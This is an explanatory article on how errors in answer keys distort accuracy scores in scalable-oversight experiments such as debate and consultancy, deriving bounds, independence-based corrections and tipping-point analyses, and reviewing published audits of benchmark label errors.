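# How answer-key errors could change the results of AI oversight experiments: bounds and tipping-point analyses

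## What a score against an imperfect answer key can show

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people and models checking their work. In experiments on this problem, a judge has to decide which answer to a question is right. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, gets help from an AI system or a human expert who knows something the judge doesn't. The procedure that governs this help is called an oversight protocol. Experimenters test a protocol by comparing the judge's decisions with an answer key, a list of the answers they take to be right.

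Answer keys contain mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many, because experimenters would fix any they knew about. The accuracy reported in an oversight experiment is therefore the rate at which the judge agrees with the key, and the judge's real accuracy could be higher or lower.

### A typical experiment

Much of this research compares two protocols. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the correct answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the rest (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments and reports that judges tend to be less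 accurate under this arrangement than under debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both debate and consultancy with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements by hand, one true and one false in each pair, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it amounted to exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Non-experts picked a statement before the debate and again after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. All four percentages depend on which statement in each pair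 the researchers marked as true.

Experimenters also use the answer key to assign roles. If they have labeled the two statements in a pair the wrong way round, a consultant told to defend the false one will actually be defending the truth, and a judge who finds the argument convincing will be right but get no credit.

The score, *a*, is the share of questions on which the judge's answer matches the key. True accuracy, *p*, is the share on which the judge's answer is right. The key error rate, ε, is the share on which the key is wrong. If some questions are judged more often than others, each should count in ε as often as it counts in the score. When *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) defines accuracy as the percentage of correct judgments against factual ground truth, that percentage is *p* if the ground truth has no errors and *a* if it does. For two protocols, the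 measured difference, *d*, is the difference between their scores, and the true difference, *D*, is the difference between their true accuracies. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, *d* between debate and consultancy after the intervention is about 8.9 percentage points, computed here from the published figures. Their main tests instead compare each protocol with the judges' earlier answers.

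### Four kinds of question

On a question with two possible answers, the key is either right or wrong and the judge either matches it or doesn't, so there are four kinds of question. Suppose a judge answers ten such questions and matches the key on seven, and the key is wrong on exactly two of the ten. The questions could then be divided among the four kinds in three ways, because the judge could have matched the key on none, one or both of the two questions where the key is wrong.

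| Kind of question | The judge is actually | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, judge matches it | right | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Key right, judge differs | wrong | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Key wrong, judge matches it | wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Key wrong, judge differs | right | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **70%** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **True accuracy** | | **50%** | **70%** | **90%** |

The experimenter sees seven matches and three mismatches in every case, yet the judge in case A is guessing and the judge in case C is very good. What varies is the wrong-key agreement rate, *q*: among questions with a wrong key, the share on which the judge gives the key's answer. It is 100% in case A, 50% in case B and zero in case C. A larger experiment would not help. Ten thousand questions in the same proportions would pin down the score very precisely and leave *q* as unknown as before. (With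 three or more possible answers there is a further complication, since a judge who rejects a wrong key may have chosen some other wrong answer.)

Mistakes in the key can make a judge look better than it is, as Case A shows, so the score is not necessarily a cautious estimate. Medical researchers met the same problem when they evaluated new diagnostic tests against imperfect reference tests. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) reviews that literature and distinguishes "apparent" performance, measured against the reference, from true performance. Apparent performance understates true performance when the two tests err independently, but may overstate it when their errors are correlated.

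### Trusting the key, correcting for it, or reporting a range

An analyst who trusts the key sets ε to zero and reports the score as the accuracy. This does little harm when ε is small. Only questions with a wrong key can make *p* and *a* differ, so the two never differ by more than ε. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a single accuracy figure is off by at most one percentage point. Key errors become a problem when their rate is comparable to the effects under study, and they become a problem at lower error rates for more specific measures. For example, Obradović re-examined a widely used COVID-19 antigen test that had appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when judged against laboratory PCR tests. If PCR itself misses one infection in ten and never gives a false positive, the estimated true figure is between 20% and 23.9%.

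Another response is to correct the score. Suppose the key errs equally often whichever answer is true, and suppose also that, given the true answer, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. This second assumption is the one meant here by independent key errors. The judge then matches the key when both are right, on a share *p*(1 − ε) of questions, and when both are wrong, on a share (1 − *p*)ε. Setting the sum equal to *a* and solving gives

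*p* = (*a* − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With a score of 70% and a key error rate of 20%, the corrected accuracy is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which implies that a judge who errs on 17% of all questions also errs on only 17% of the questions where the key is wrong.

Gart and Buck published a correction of this kind in 1966 to estimate a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). According to Sherwin's reconstruction in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022), they wrote down the test's rates of agreement with the reference and solved for the true values, taking the reference's own error rates and the prevalence of the disease as known. Sherwin's worked example, a test with an apparent sensitivity of 76% in 110 patients, shows how much the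 answer depends on those inputs. The corrected sensitivity is 91% if the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, but 85% if the reference has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%.

The correction works when its assumptions hold. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested a version equivalent to Gart and Buck's on simulated data with known true values. It recovered those values when the errors were independent but failed when they were clearly dependent. Even with independent errors, it could return values below zero or above one for very rare or very common diseases. The formula above can do this too. A score of 90% with a key error rate of 20% gives an accuracy of 117%, so the score, the key error rate and the assumption of independence cannot all be right.

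There are good reasons to expect the judge's errors to depend on the key's errors in oversight experiments. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because they share training corpora, benchmarks, synthetic data and distillation pipelines (distillation is training one model on another's outputs). Their errors can therefore depend on each other in arbitrary ways even once the true label is fixed. The same reasoning applies directly to an AI judge scored against a key that another AI model wrote or filtered. Human judges can also share the key's errors, since a popular misconception can mislead both the judge and the person who wrote the key. But a good debate might also expose the key's mistake to the judge, which pushes *q* the other way, and the analyst can't tell from the score which effect is larger.

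Latent-class models are a more ambitious way to get a single number. They treat the true answer as a hidden variable and estimate it, along with each observer's error rates, from the pattern of agreement alone. Walter and Irwig (1988) count the unknowns in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Each observer has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate, and the prevalence is also unknown, so *R* observers give 2*R* + 1 unknowns. The data provide 2^*R* − 1 independent frequencies. A judge and a key are two observers, which makes five unknowns and three frequencies. With a third observer there are seven of each, and the model can be solved if the observers err independently given the truth.

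Walter and Irwig's example shows why that proviso matters. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Under the model, the readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Reader 2 may well be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors and so confirming each other's mistakes.

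This failure can be severe with language models. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each item ten times and fitted a standard latent-class model. The resulting 95% intervals for the rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of dependence, and adding a parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced part of the benchmark. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, instead relax the independence assumption by requiring three or more measurements to be independent only after conditioning on observed features of each item, such as the difficulty of a text. This accounts only for shared causes of error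 that the analyst has measured.

The remaining option is to report a range instead of a single number. The bounds, or identified set, are all the values of the true quantity that fit the data and the stated assumptions, and they are sharp if those assumptions justify no narrower set. The analyst has to assume a maximum error rate for the key, but nothing about *q*. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved the basic result: if at most a share λ of the records is wrong, the true share lies within λ of the observed share, cut off at zero and one, and this range can't be narrowed without further information. For the judge who scored 70% with up to 20% of the key wrong, the bounds are 50% and 90%, the two extremes of the table. Horowitz and Manski illustrated the result with US household incomes for 1989. About 51.5% of households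 had incomes under $30,000 in the official figures, but the Census Bureau had filled in missing data for up to 12.1% of households. If the filled-in incomes could be wrong in any way, the true share lay between 39.4% and 63.6%.

Such ranges can be criticized for being wide and for requiring the analyst to commit to a maximum error rate, which someone reporting a plain score never mentions. Horowitz and Manski were not persuaded by the second criticism, because without a ceiling on the error rate one cannot assess how far off the plain estimate might be. Their reply seems right for oversight experiments too, since someone who reports 70% as accuracy also assumes that ε is close to zero.

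### How the method developed

Gart and Buck needed both known error rates and independence, and later authors loosened these requirements. In 1981, Thibodeau bounded the bias without assuming independence, but according to Obradović, the argument still required the two tests to be positively correlated and the reference to be at least as accurate as the test under study. An oversight experiment might violate that last condition precisely when a protocol works well. Horowitz and Manski's result required neither condition and applied to data errors of any origin. The journal version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), argued that estimating bounds is "more natural" than estimating a single value that the data cannot determine.

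Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018) brought the idea back to diagnostic testing in *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, while trying to evaluate a marker for acute kidney injury. They showed that a given set of results is compatible with independence only for some values of disease prevalence, so the assumption can be impossible, not just doubtful. They also derived bounds on sensitivity and specificity for a reference with known error rates. These bounds were tight enough to be useful in some cases and quite wide in others. Obradović then derived sharp joint bounds on sensitivity and specificity, including for a reference whose error rates are known only approximately. Chen and colleagues have since applied the approach to panels of language models.

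### Bounds and tipping points

To compute bounds, an analyst assumes a key error rate and works out the range of possible results. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst instead picks a conclusion and finds the smallest departure from a correct key that would overturn it. For example, one conclusion might be that the judge with seven matches out of ten does better than a coin flip. With one wrong entry in the key, the judge's true accuracy could be as low as 60%, which is still better than chance, but with two it could be 50%, so the tipping point is a key error rate of 20%. Horowitz and Manski defined a related quantity, the identification breakdown point, as the error rate at which the bounds first reach the edge of the possible range. For a score of 70%, the breakdown point is 30%, where the upper bound reaches 100%, so a conclusion can be overturned at an error rate well below it.

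The same reversal works for a comparison between protocols. If the conclusion is, for example, that debate beats consultancy, the analyst looks for the key error rate at which *D* could be zero. An analyst can calculate a tipping point without estimating how many entries in the key are wrong, but needs that estimate to interpret it. A tipping point of 20% is reassuring if at most 5% of the key is wrong, and worrying if 25% might be.

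## Deciding what counts as a key error and how common it could be

To find a plausible range for ε, the analyst has to decide which faults in a question count as key errors and then look for evidence of how often they occur.

### Kinds of faulty question

A word problem in SVAMP, a collection of grade-school math questions, describes a boy who brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. It asks how many he brought. The key gives 9, which is plainly wrong because he brought 6. SVAMP is one of fifteen benchmarks in which *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors.

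Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes one from GSM8K, another set of math problems. A man pays for three hours in a horse-drawn carriage. The first hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The answer in the key is $75, which assumes that the second and third hours cost $30 each. If the price doubles every hour, the total is $105.

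A question can also have no right option. Land and Bikel traced one such case to a calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk. The correct answer is 209.1 meters, but the ten-option version in the MMLU-Pro benchmark has 198.7 as its key. JudgeBench, which asks a judge to pick the better of two model answers, inherited that key and paired 198.7 with 202.7, so both answers are wrong.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also covers grading faults, where an automatic scorer rejects a right answer because of its format. These matter less in oversight experiments because the judge usually picks one of two options.

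Different kinds of fault distort a score in different directions. If both options are defensible, the judge can't be wrong, so the score on that question can only be too low. If neither option is right, the score can only be too high. A wrong key makes the score too high if the judge matches it and too low if the judge doesn't. An analyst can count every faulty question in ε, and the resulting range will be valid but wider than necessary. This is because the lower limit on true accuracy only has to allow for wrong keys and questions with no right option, while the upper limit only has to allow for wrong keys and questions where both options are defensible.

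The definition of a key error can change the error rate a great deal. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five datasets for oversight research. One of them, CELS, has 113 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The main reviewers always preferred the official answer to its alternative, so they found no key errors for a task in which the judge picks the better option. But on two questions a surgical reviewer thought that an unlisted option would have been best, and on 18 others a Lojban reviewer argued that neither sentence was grammatical. Counting the surgical questions gives an error rate of 1.8%, and counting all 20 gives 17.7%. The sensible choice is the definition that matches what the experimenters asked the judge to do.

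The estimated error rate also depends on the rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult expert-written questions, reports that experts disputed about 18% of answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as disputed.

### Scoring questions with several right answers

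*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to score questions that have no single right answer. In its example, the question is whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may remember a wartime slur. Both "yes" and "no" therefore belong to the valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable reading. The paper defines true performance as the share of responses in this set. In its simulations, scoring against a single recorded answer understated true performance, and the gap widened as the share of questions with more than one valid answer grew.

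Finding every valid answer to every question would take a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose a performance interval that needs less information. The prevalence bound uses only an estimate of how many questions are indeterminate, meaning they have more than one valid answer. Suppose a judge matches the key on 70 of 100 questions, and 20 of the 100 may have two valid answers. True performance is 70% if all 30 mismatches are on ordinary questions, but it could be as high as 90% if 20 of them are on indeterminate ones. The partition bound also uses knowledge of which questions are in doubt. If the judge missed the key on only 12 of those 20, the upper limit falls to 82%.

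The example assumes that the recorded answer is always one of the valid ones, so wrong keys need a separate allowance. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that researchers often can't drop every ambiguous question, because many judgments about safety and harm are inherently ambiguous. Ignoring the ambiguity can also lead researchers to choose a worse AI judge. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings.

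### Checking a random sample

The most direct evidence about ε comes from experts who check a random sample of keys. With an error rate of ε, the chance that 100 randomly drawn keys are all right is (1 − ε)^100. This falls to 5% when ε is 2.95%, so an audit that finds no errors in 100 keys still allows a rate of about 3%. If the auditors find five errors in 100, the exact 95% limits are 1.6% and 11.3%. At the lower rate a sample would contain five or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate it would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. (The 3% figure is a one-sided limit. The two-sided version is 3.6%.)

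These limits treat each key as an independent draw. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of competition math problems, reports an expert audit that found no errors in 209 variants, which gives an upper limit of 1.4%. But variants from the same family share a program that computes the answer, so one bug could make several keys wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%. Keys in reading-comprehension sets may not be independent either, because one person may have written several questions about the same story.

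Estimating an error rate precisely takes many checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested audit methods on 30,908 image labels, of which 8.09% were wrong. Its best method, which lets auditors look at the results as they go and stop at any time, typically needed about 1,400 checks to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. An audit with a sample size fixed in advance would need roughly 750, calculated here with the standard formula.

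The sample also has to represent the questions in use. For *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems' long-term memory, annotators checked 100 items, 70 of which came from the minority that an automated probe had rejected. They accepted 69% of the answers in that sample. When the results are reweighted to match the 784 answerable items that were released, the acceptance rate is about 97.8%. An analyst who used the unweighted rate would set ε at 31% instead of about 2%. Analysts can sample separately within groups, as *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) did with 100 random questions from each of 57 subjects, as long as they weight the results afterward.

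Auditors' instructions can push the measured error rate up or down. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, used an audit prompt that said to reject an item when in doubt, because a flawed item distorts comparisons while a missing one only reduces coverage. This rule works well for cleaning a benchmark, but the share of rejected items will tend to overstate ε. *From Small to Large* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical questions, used a procedure that favored the published key. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged suspect keys, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each flag. A flag stood only if the reviewer also rejected the key, which happened for 125 of 136 flags. An analyst who wants a safe upper bound on ε should prefer an audit that rejects doubtful items.

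### Using agreement by a strong reader

It is often easier to measure how often a well-informed reader agrees with the key. The reader might be an expert with unlimited time, a leading AI model, or a participant who sees everything the judge doesn't, such as the debaters who rated the key in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. The reader's rate of disagreement is not necessarily a ceiling on ε.

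This works if the reader and the key err independently. On a two-option question, let *r* be the reader's true accuracy. The reader disagrees with the key when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share

ε + (1 − *r*)(1 − 2ε)

of questions. As long as the key is right more often than not, the second term can't be negative, so ε is at most one minus the rate of agreement. The reader's own mistakes only make this ceiling looser.

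Without independence, the ceiling can fail completely. A reader who repeats every mistake in the key and makes no others will agree with it 100% of the time, whatever ε is. Land and Bikel found something close to this in practice. On preference questions they had identified as mislabeled, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, an AI model trained to score answers, had a wrong-key agreement rate of 78%, against 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which.

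This makes it hard to interpret high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. GPT-6 Astra matches the key on 96.3% of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Under independence, at most 3.7% of the keys are wrong. But one of GPQA's creators warns in a post on NYU's website that models can eventually gain points by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

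Agreement also stops being informative once someone has used it to select the questions. According to the same post, expert validators matched the key on 65% of the full GPQA set, or 74% after allowing for cases where a validator's own account revealed a mistake. The Diamond subset keeps only questions on which both validators matched the key, or one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. All of the Diamond questions would be sound if validators never agreed with a wrong key, but they can, so the post's author puts the true share somewhere between 74% and 100%. The author guesses that such false agreement is rare but has not measured it.

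### What automated checkers can establish

Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use software to find suspect keys. Land and Bikel's checker uses the fact that stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, but less often when its key is wrong. It fits two curves to each question's results, one in which very strong models always match the key and one in which they never do, and flags the question if the second fits better. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. After they removed ties and questions on which the models were unanimous, it flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164.

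That is 4.6% of the items, but the share flagged is not an estimate of ε. In fact, flags alone rule out nothing. Suppose a checker flags a share *w* of all keys, and let θ be the share of keys that are actually wrong. If the checker happened to flag right and wrong keys equally often, the total flagged would be

θ*w* + (1 − θ)*w* = *w*

for every value of θ from 0 to 1. So any error rate fits the data. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of checkers and any pattern of flags. It also holds if the analyst assumes that wrong keys are at least as likely as right ones to draw a flag, because "at least as likely" still allows the two rates to be equal.

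To learn anything about θ, the analyst needs outside evidence on how well the checker works. Let *a*\* be the least its sensitivity could be (the share of wrong keys it flags), and *b* the least its specificity could be (the share of right keys it leaves alone). The flagged keys include at least *a*\*θ wrong ones, so *w* ≥ *a*\*θ. At most, they include all the wrong keys and a share 1 − *b* of the right ones, so *w* ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*). Solving each inequality for θ gives the bounds of Chen and colleagues:

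max(0, (*w* + *b* − 1) / *b*) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, *w* / *a*\*).

For yes-or-no flags, these bounds are sharp. If a checker flags 10% of keys and has a specificity of at least 0.95 and a sensitivity of at least 0.70, the share of wrong keys is between 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. The share is 5.3% if the checker catches every wrong key and also flags 5% of the right ones, and 14.3% if it raises no false alarms but misses 30% of the wrong keys. If its specificity could be as low as 0.90, the lower bound would be zero, because false alarms could account for every flag.

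The value of *a*\* is hard to justify. Chen and colleagues recommend using lower confidence limits from a separate validation sample, but such samples contain few wrong keys. If experts check 100 random keys and find five wrong, all of which the checker had flagged, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the checker's sensitivity is still only 55%. That raises the upper bound in the example to about 18%. The experts' audit by itself gives an upper limit of 11.3%, so here the checker does not lower the upper bound. The checker becomes useful when it can be tested on many known errors that resemble those in the key under study.

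Land and Bikel compared a checker's flags with reference labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each key. By those labels, 81% of the flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, and so were 3% of the unflagged ones. The combined rate, computed here from the published figures, is between 6% and 7%. The checker caught only a little over half of the faulty items, because there were so many unflagged items that 3% of them made up almost half of the total. The reference labels are also open to doubt. When Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key that they would have called subjective.

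Rates also varied widely within the collection. The checker flagged fewer than 1% of the GSM8K items but 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, which often pairs a one-sentence "correct" answer with a detailed alternative. It flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, but these may be false alarms. GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting, and when strong models all choose the same wrong option, the question looks just like one with a wrong key.

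### Published error rates

Recent audits of question sets that are used in oversight research, or that resemble those, have produced very different rates.

| Question set | Questions checked | Who checked | Share in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Recchia and colleagues) | All 198 | Subject experts, mostly with PhDs | 3.5% |
| CELS (Recchia and colleagues) | All 113 | Two or three specialists per question | 0% to 17.7%, depending on definition |
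| MedQA, difficult selection (Recchia and colleagues) | All 319 | Two clinicians per question | 30.4% |
| Four medical sets (*From Small to Large*) | 612 of 3,076, mostly suspect | Claude Opus 5.5 and a second reviewer | 20.4% of those checked |
| Seven preference and multiple-choice sets (Land and Bikel) | 19,164 | GPT-5.4, weighing other models' arguments | 6% to 7% (computed here) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (*Humanity's Last Exam*) | Sample of 200 | Expert reviewers, with replies from question writers | 15.4% |

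Differences in method probably explain much of this variation. The GPQA experts reviewed a written solution that argued for the official answer, which may have inclined them to accept it. The clinicians who checked MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not see the key. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions (30.4%), but Recchia and colleagues do not conclude that 97 keys are wrong, and the figure is best read as a loose upper bound on the rate of key errors. The questions were hard, and most of the clinicians had trained in the UK, while the exam assumes US practice. The clinicians also saw an answer from GPT-4, which disagreed with the key on 80% of the questions. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did poorly on this set, and the share on which neither clinician matched the key was 25%, compared with 37% before the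 warning.

The 20.4% in the medical audit also applies only to the 612 questions checked, not to the whole collection. Those included 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the main comparison missed, and only 60 drawn at random from the questions that all twelve got right. The 125 keys whose flags stood make up 4.1% of all 3,076 questions, which is a minimum if the flags are correct, because nobody checked the rest. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and swapped only two nearly tied models in the ranking.

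### Why a filtered subset can have a different rate

Experimenters often keep only difficult questions, because an oversight protocol can't help a judge who already knows the answer. This can concentrate key errors, since a question with a wrong key looks difficult when models or people who answer it correctly are marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In the full validation set, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers were marked wrong on.

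Guo's formula for the error rate in a filtered subset is ε*c*/*f*, where ε is the error rate in the full set, *f* is the share of all questions that pass the filter and *c* is the share of wrongly keyed questions that pass it. In the ImageNet case, about 21% of the mislabeled images passed the filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones (computed here from Guo's figures). Since *c* can't exceed one, the rate in the subset is at most ε/*f*. If 3% of the keys in a source dataset are wrong and an experimenter keeps the hardest tenth of the questions, up to 30% of the keys in the experiment could be wrong.

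Careful selection by people may remove the excess. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier got wrong. One annotator who couldn't see the labels found about 10% of a sample mislabeled, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

Oversight experiments can combine a filter that raises the share of wrong keys with one that lowers it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate on questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set. The experimenters kept a question only if fewer than half of the annotators working under a time limit had chosen the official answer, which favors wrong keys. They also required that every annotator without a time limit had chosen it and that the question's writer agreed, which screens out wrong keys. Some wrong keys can still pass the second check, because the annotators'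 votes determined the official answer and an ambiguous passage can mislead all of its readers in the same way. The error rate for QuALITY as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among the selected questions, and the audit sample should come from the questions that the judges actually saw.

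## Bounding the true accuracy of one protocol

Given an upper limit on ε, an analyst can use the score to bound the judge's true accuracy, and the bounds hold however the judge's mistakes relate to the answer key's. Assumptions about that relation can narrow the bounds, but the two most common ones contradict each other for any judge who does better than chance.

### From the score to a range

On a two-option question, the judge can be right by matching a correct key or by rejecting a wrong one. The judge matches the key on a share *a* of all questions, but a share ε*q* consists of matches with wrong keys, which are mistakes. The judge rejects a wrong key on a share ε(1 − *q*), and all of those answers are right because there is only one other option. True accuracy is therefore

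*p* = (*a* − ε*q*) + ε(1 − *q*) = *a* + ε(1 − 2*q*).

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, *p* lies between *a* − ε and *a* + ε, in line with Horowitz and Manski's result.

Suppose a judge answers 200 questions and matches the key on 168 of them, a score of 84%, and 15 of the key's 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of 7.5%. If the judge gave the key's answer on all 15, then 153 of the judge's answers are right, or 76.5%. If the judge rejected the key's answer on all 15, then 183 are right, or 91.5%. So the judge is much better than guessing but less accurate than the key, which is right on 92.5% of the questions. A judge may well be more accurate than the key, but no score against that key could prove it, because the lower limit, *a* − ε, would have to exceed the key's accuracy, 1 − ε, and that would take a score above 100%.

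Sometimes *a* − ε or *a* + ε falls outside the range from 0 to 100%, and the right way to trim it depends on what the analyst knows about ε. Suppose the judge matches the key on 192 of the 200 questions, or 96%. Adding 7.5 points gives 103.5%. If 7.5% is only the most that ε could be, the upper limit is 100%, because the key might be wrong on exactly the eight questions where the judge differs from it. But if exactly 15 keys are wrong, the judge can have rejected at most eight of them and must have matched at least seven. True accuracy is then at most 193 out of 200, or 96.5%. In general, when the analyst knows ε exactly and *a* + ε is more than 1, the upper limit is 2 − *a* − ε. (Likewise, the lower limit is ε − *a* if ε is larger than *a*, but scores are rarely that low.)

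### Questions with four options

With four options, a judge who rejects a wrong key may choose another wrong answer. Let *g* be the share of wrong-key questions on which the judge gives the right answer. With two options, *g* is always 1 − *q*, but with four it can be smaller. True accuracy becomes

*p* = *a* + ε(*g* − *q*).

The limits are still *a* − ε and *a* + ε, but the judge can reach the upper one only by finding the right answer to every question with a wrong key, which is difficult when the questions are hard. The values between the limits also change. With two options, a judge who rejects half of the wrong keys has a true accuracy equal to the score. With four options, if the judge rejects half of the wrong keys but finds the right answer in only a third of those cases, *g* is one sixth, and a score of 84% corresponds to a true accuracy of 81.5%.

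### If the errors are independent

With two options, the judge matches a wrong key exactly when the judge is mistaken, so under independence *q* equals the judge's overall error rate, 1 − *p*. Substituting this into the formula for *p* gives the correction introduced earlier, (*a* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For the judge who scored 84%, the corrected accuracy is 0.765/0.85, or 90%.

The number of options makes little difference here. If a judge facing four options is equally accurate whether the key is right or wrong, a score of 84% implies a true accuracy between 90% and 90.8%. The true accuracy is 90% if every mistake on a question with a wrong key matches the key's answer, and 90.8% if none does.

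*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for answers that people mark as right or wrong. If the graders pass a share *s* of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, true accuracy is (*a* − α)/(*s* − α). Setting *s* to 1 − ε and α to ε gives the two-option formula. When the graders' two error rates differ, the correction can lower a score that the two-option formula would raise. For example, if graders pass every right answer and 15% of the wrong ones, a measured score of 84% corresponds to a true accuracy of 81.2%.

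A high score can rule out independence, as in the earlier example where the correction gave 117%. If the key is right more than half the time, the corrected accuracy stays within 100% only if *a* is at most 1 − ε, which is the score a perfect judge would get, since it loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that the same ceiling holds for any number of options. The proof assumes that the key's errors depend only on the true answer, and that for each true answer the key gives that answer more often than any particular wrong one. They also point out that a large neural network can match 100% of its training labels, errors included. An AI judge that saw the key during training could exceed the ceiling in the same way.

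The judge who scored 96% against a key with 7.5% errors doesn't meet the condition. That judge agreed with at least seven of the key's 15 wrong answers, so *q* is at least 47%. Independence would require *q* to equal the judge's error rate, which is at most 11.5%. In a small experiment, this gap could be partly luck.

Meeting the condition proves much less, because a score of 84% is compatible with independence for every ε from 0 to 16%. The corrected accuracy rises from 84% to 100% over that range, so the analyst still needs outside evidence about ε. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) similarly proves that, for a single annotator whose errors depend only on the true label, a continuous range of error rates fits the same data.

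Medical researchers sometimes check their assumptions by seeing whether they produce impossible results. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluates software that looks for signs of stroke in CT scans, using radiologists' consensus as the reference. Its analysis drew error rates for the radiologists at random 50,000 times and corrected the software's results for each draw. It discarded any draw that implied a negative number of patients, and reported the share of draws that remained as evidence of how well the assumed rates fit the data. This is good practice, but every correction assumes that the software's errors are independent of the radiologists' errors. The spread of results therefore reflects uncertainty about how often the radiologists err, but not the possibility that the software makes the same mistakes.

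### If the judge repeats the key's errors

In contrast to independence, Obradović formalizes an assumption called the "tendency to wrongly agree". It says that when the reference test errs, the test under study is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. Valenstein discussed the idea informally in 1990, with an example in which the two tests shared every error. In medicine, the assumption is plausible when both tests use the same kind of sample. If a swab misses the virus, a laboratory PCR test and a rapid antigen test will probably both come back negative.

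For a judge scored against a key, this means that *q* is at least 50%. The term 1 − 2*q* is then zero or negative, so true accuracy can't be higher than the score. The range for the judge who scored 84% shrinks to between 76.5% and 84%. (With four options, it is enough that the judge gives the key's wrong answer at least as often as the right one.)

Assuming independence raises the estimate from 84% to 90%, while assuming that the judge tends to repeat the key's errors keeps it at 84% or lower. The two assumptions can't both be true for a judge who does better than chance on two-option questions, because independence makes *q* equal to the judge's error rate, which is below 50%.

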